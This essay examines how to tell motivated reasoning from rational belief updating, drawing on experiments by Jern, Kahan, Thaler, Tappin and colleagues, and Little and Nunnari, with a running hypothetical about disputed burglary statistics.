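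Whether Martin commits either of them depends on what evidence Vickers offers. If Vickers says his neighbours have told him about dozens of unreported burglaries, Martin has to rely mostly on his honesty and is right to question it. If Vickers reads out a police report that anyone can look up, his honesty hardly matters. He could still have picked two years that suited him, but Martin can check the other years. Once Martin can read the report, his doubt about 212 and 250 is unreasonable, even if everything he says about Vickers is true.

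A fact about a speaker can give a listener reason to stop relying on a claim without giving any reason to think it false. In an example from Goldman, a driver sits in a parked car with his eyes closed while someone nearby describes the make and colour of passing cars. The driver has some reason to believe the descriptions until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. He should then stop relying on them, but he has learned nothing about the cars.

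A proponent's hypocrisy is usually a weaker reason for doubt than it feels. In 2007 critics of Al Gore pointed out that his house in Nashville used many times more electricity than the average American home. That might suggest he did not take his own warnings seriously, or that cutting emissions is harder than he implied. But the evidence for warming came from thermometers, ice cores and satellites, and did not depend on how much electricity he used.

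### Two explanations for the same behaviour

Researchers often cannot tell whether someone who disputes bad news does so because they want it to be false or because they sincerely hold beliefs that differ from the researchers' own.

Jern and colleagues illustrate this with a half-finished game of chess. Alice and Bob look at the board and agree that white is winning. Both reason sensibly from this evidence, but Alice concludes that Smith is the better player and Bob concludes that Jones is, because each thinks a different man is playing white.

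They applied the idea to the most famous study of polarisation, by Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper in 1979. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two invented studies, one showing that it deters crime and one showing that it does not, and each side became more convinced of its original view. Ross later called this contrary to any rational strategy for using evidence.

Jern and colleagues found that the same evidence can reasonably push two people further apart. Suppose a study gives the right answer nine times in ten if the expert consensus is correct, but only half the time if the consensus is wrong, because researchers tend to find what they expect. Alice thinks the probability that the death penalty works is 0.8, Bob thinks it is 0.2, and each thinks most experts disagree with them. Conflicting studies suggest that the consensus is wrong, so each takes them as support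 for their own view. With the probabilities in this example, Alice should raise her estimate from 0.80 to about 0.88, and Bob should lower his from 0.20 to about 0.12.

This shows only that the participants could have been rational. Jern and colleagues say they do not know what the participants assumed, and one detail of the results fits their model badly. Supporters who had already read the favourable study became slightly more convinced after reading the unfavourable one, whereas the model predicts they would become less convinced. The model also cannot explain why, in some similar studies, only people with strong opinions diverged. When the researchers simulated people with randomly chosen assumptions, using the kinds of network that allow such divergence, it occurred in about 5 to 12 per cent of trials.

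The difficulty goes beyond particular experiments. *Directional motives and different priors are observationally equivalent* gives a mathematical argument that, on one natural model of wishful thinking, anyone whose wishes affect their beliefs responds to any evidence exactly as a perfectly rational person with some different starting opinion would.

A simplified version uses the burglary numbers. Suppose Joan's honest odds that burglary is rising are 3 to 7, but her dislike of cameras makes her halve the odds whenever she thinks about it. Her credence is then about 0.18 instead of 0.30. A careful official raises the alarm, Joan triples her odds as she should, and she ends at 0.39. Her neighbour has no feelings about cameras and started at 0.18. He triples his odds and also ends at 0.39. Their answers will match however much evidence arrives, so we cannot tell from their responses to it which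 of them is swayed by a wish. Neither side of the debate can use this argument as a defence, because answers that fit Bayes' rule can still be motivated.

James Druckman and Mary McGrath argued in *The evidence for motivated reasoning in climate change preference formation* (2019) that people who reject a report from climate scientists may be trying hard to be accurate but start from different ideas about which sources are credible. Campaigners might get such people to listen by using a different messenger. This wouldn't work on people who are defending a conclusion, because they would find fault with the new messenger too.

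Random assignment does not fully solve the problem. Tappin, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Thinking clearly about causal inferences of politically motivated reasoning*, criticise two standard designs. In one, participants read about identical research with opposite conclusions, as when Robert Linden, the invented meteorologist, either accepted or doubted dangerous warming. In the other, identical information comes from friendly or hostile politicians. Both designs need excludability, which means that the assignment affects answers only through the cause the researchers want to study. But changing Linden's conclusion changes both how welcome it is and how well it fits what readers already believe. A Democratic politician's name on a message may both put Republicans off and give them information about the message's reliability.

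How stubborn people appear also depends on what a study measures. In *Bayesian or biased?* (2020), Tappin, Pennycook and Rand point out that the heavy coffee drinkers in Kunda's caffeine study criticised the article but also raised their estimates of their own risk substantially. Recording only the criticism would have made them look much more stubborn than they were.

### Catching a motive

Those who still see motivated reasoning in these results can reply that a possible innocent explanation is not necessarily the true one. If every unwelcome claim comes from someone the listener considers unreliable, his judgements of reliability start to look like excuses. Kahan's *The Politically Motivated Reasoning Paradigm, Part 1* proposes a more exact way to distinguish politically motivated reasoning from a Bayesian search for the truth. In his account, the motive affects how much weight people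 give to new evidence, so the same study counts for more when it supports their group's position. The Cultural Cognition Project, which he runs, has also suggested studying unfamiliar subjects, about which people should have few earlier beliefs.

Unfamiliar topics help, but people can still bring general opinions to them, for example about whether industry tells the truth. Experimenters have therefore looked for situations in which they know how a rational person would respond.

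The economist Michael Thaler designed an experiment for *The Fake News Effect* (2020) that separates the effect of what people want to believe from the effect of what they already believe. A version about burglary would begin by asking a resident for a number of burglaries that she thinks is equally likely to be too high or too low, say 230. She then receives a message that the true number is higher. It comes either from a source that is always right or from one that is always wrong, and she has to say how likely it is to be the reliable one. Because she thought higher and lower equally likely, the message gives her no clue about its source, and her answer should be the same whether the message is "higher" or "lower". Thaler's participants tended to put more trust in messages that supported what they wanted to believe. Differences in prior belief cannot explain this, because each question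 was based on the participant's own guess.

In the first study of *Bayesian or biased?*, 501 Americans rated how likely 16 political statements were to be true. Half the statements flattered Democrats and half flattered Republicans. After each rating they saw the word TRUE or FALSE, which they knew to be accurate two times in three. Someone who gave a statement a 60 per cent chance and then saw TRUE should have moved to 75 per cent, so the researchers could compare people's revised ratings with the correct ones. People who scored better on a test of analytic thinking came closer to the correct ratings, and there was little evidence that their skill made them more politically biased. Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand later found much the same about numerate people reading tables on contentious issues.

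These tests are clean because they use artificial information. In *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, Little and Nunnari (2025) wanted to use real political information, so they relied on a different feature of rational learning, which is that the order in which a person receives two pieces of information should not affect the final belief. If learning a party's position gives people a motive to dismiss the other side's reasons, learning it before reading those reasons should affect their beliefs more than learning it afterwards.

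They tested this with real American ballot proposals. An endorsement from participants' own party moved their voting intentions more than twice as much as a good reason did, but it made no difference whether the endorsement came before or after the reasons. People seemed to treat the endorsement as information, as Tappin, Berinsky and Rand had found with the positions of party leaders.

In a second experiment, without party endorsements, Little and Nunnari randomly assigned people to argue for or against a proposal. When participants learned their side only after reading the information, those arguing in favour were about 7 per cent more likely to say they would vote for the proposal than those arguing against it. When they knew their side beforehand, the gap was nearly 12 per cent. Participants could learn nothing about the proposal from a randomly assigned side, so there is no obvious rational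 explanation for the difference.

Researchers could use chance in the same way to test solution aversion, by telling residents that a coin toss had decided whether the burglary figures came with a proposal for cameras or for free locks. Residents could then infer nothing about the speaker's motives from the remedy, so suspicion of the speaker could not explain a difference between the two groups. Paying residents for accurate estimates of the number of burglaries, as Stoetzer and Zimmermann did for estimates of scientific opinion, would discourage protest answers. If the residents who read about cameras still gave lower estimates, it would be hard to call their doubt reasonable.

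Little and Nunnari suggest that politicians and activists may be more prone to motivated reasoning than ordinary voters because they argue so often. Their experiments measured support for proposals, so extending the suggestion to belief in problems is only a guess. If the guess is right, Vickers and whoever volunteers to speak against him are the people at the meeting most likely to misread the burglary figures.
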